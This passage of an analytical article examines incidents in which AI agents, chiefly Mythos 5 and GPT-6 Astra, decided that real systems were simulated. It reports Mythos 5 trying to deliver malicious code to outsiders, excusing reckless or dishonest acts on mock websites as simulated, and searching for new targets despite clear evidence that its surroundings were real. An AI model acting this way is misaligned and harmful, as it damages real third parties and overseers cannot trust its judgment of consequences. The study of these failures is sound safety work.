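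Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 invalid reasons, all of which pointed towards a simulation, and they take this as a sign of motivated reasoning. Part of the imbalance was to be expected, since the maintainer was real and arguments for the truth are less likely to need a bad inference. It is more telling that Mythos 5 said more often that the maintainer was simulated, and gave more invalid reasons for it, as its attack went on. A model that judged only the computer output found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs, and evidence for a link in one.

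The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of their main comparisons because it suspected a simulation too often for them to trust the results. In 89% of runs in a separate set of 100 simulated security exercises, it correctly wrote in its reasoning that the computer's output was fabricated. The figure was 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for the others. Astra still tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 32% of runs, compared with 60% for Mythos 5, but these results don't show what it would do on the real internet.

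A model that called everything simulated would be right about simulations even more often than Astra, so Astra's score there does not prove that it can detect them. How often it mistakes real tasks for simulations matters as much. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that models reasoned about being in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's real internal work. That figure covers different tasks, so it isn't directly comparable to the 89%.

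In one of these exercises, another model wrote the output that Mythos 5 saw, including a check that appeared to confirm a genuine certificate for GitHub. Mythos 5 reasoned that no test range could have the secret key behind the certificate, so it must be talking to the real GitHub. This would have been excellent reasoning on a real computer, but here the conclusion was false.

### A false instruction, a biased reader, or indifference

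The false instruction explains how Anthropic's incidents began. A model that trusts its developer should start by assuming that what the developer calls a simulation is one. Training may have strengthened this assumption, since many training environments are simulated, and Anthropic suggests that its models may lean towards that conclusion when unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on mock websites by saying, correctly, that the websites were simulated. If the habit of assuming a simulation came from training, the model learned it from its own practice rather than from what people had written about reality.

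But the instruction does not explain why Mythos 5 acknowledged real effects less readily as it saw more of the real internet. It also does not explain AISI's incident, in which the published system prompt contained no statement that the model was offline.

The later events better fit the explanation that the task biased the agents' reasoning. The strongest evidence comes from the internal research model. Copies of the model labelled 66% of its observations as signs of a real system, while the original had labelled 31% that way in its reasoning during the incident. When researchers let the model end the task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of losing its target. Without that option, it responded even to unambiguous evidence that its surroundings were real by looking for another target that might be simulated. It seems to have kept searching because it needed to finish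 the task.

Some of the bias may not require such a motive. A model that has written "this is a simulation" hundreds of times will tend to write something consistent next, just as the player in Shanahan et al.'s game of twenty questions only has to stay consistent with its earlier answers. The fading effect of the reminders also suggests this. Both causes could be at work, and the experiments on Mythos 5 do not separate them well.

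Mythos 5 was probably not completely indifferent to whether its targets were real. A single line made it abandon its original route in every rerun, and an indifferent model would have had no reason to look for a simulated registry afterwards. Some evidence does point towards indifference. Signs that the targets were real changed what the model wrote but not what it did, and in five places it noted in its reasoning that the next step would work either way. However, none of those five steps was itself harmful.

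The most likely explanation combines all three. The instruction supplied the idea of a simulation, the task and the model's own earlier text kept it from abandoning that idea despite contrary evidence, and Mythos 5 then went ahead whenever it wasn't certain that a target was real. Going ahead on that basis would have been wrong even if its probability estimates had been accurate. It once put the chance that a target was real at 5%. At that rate, an agent taking 20 such steps against different targets would hit one real target on average, so it should check before acting.
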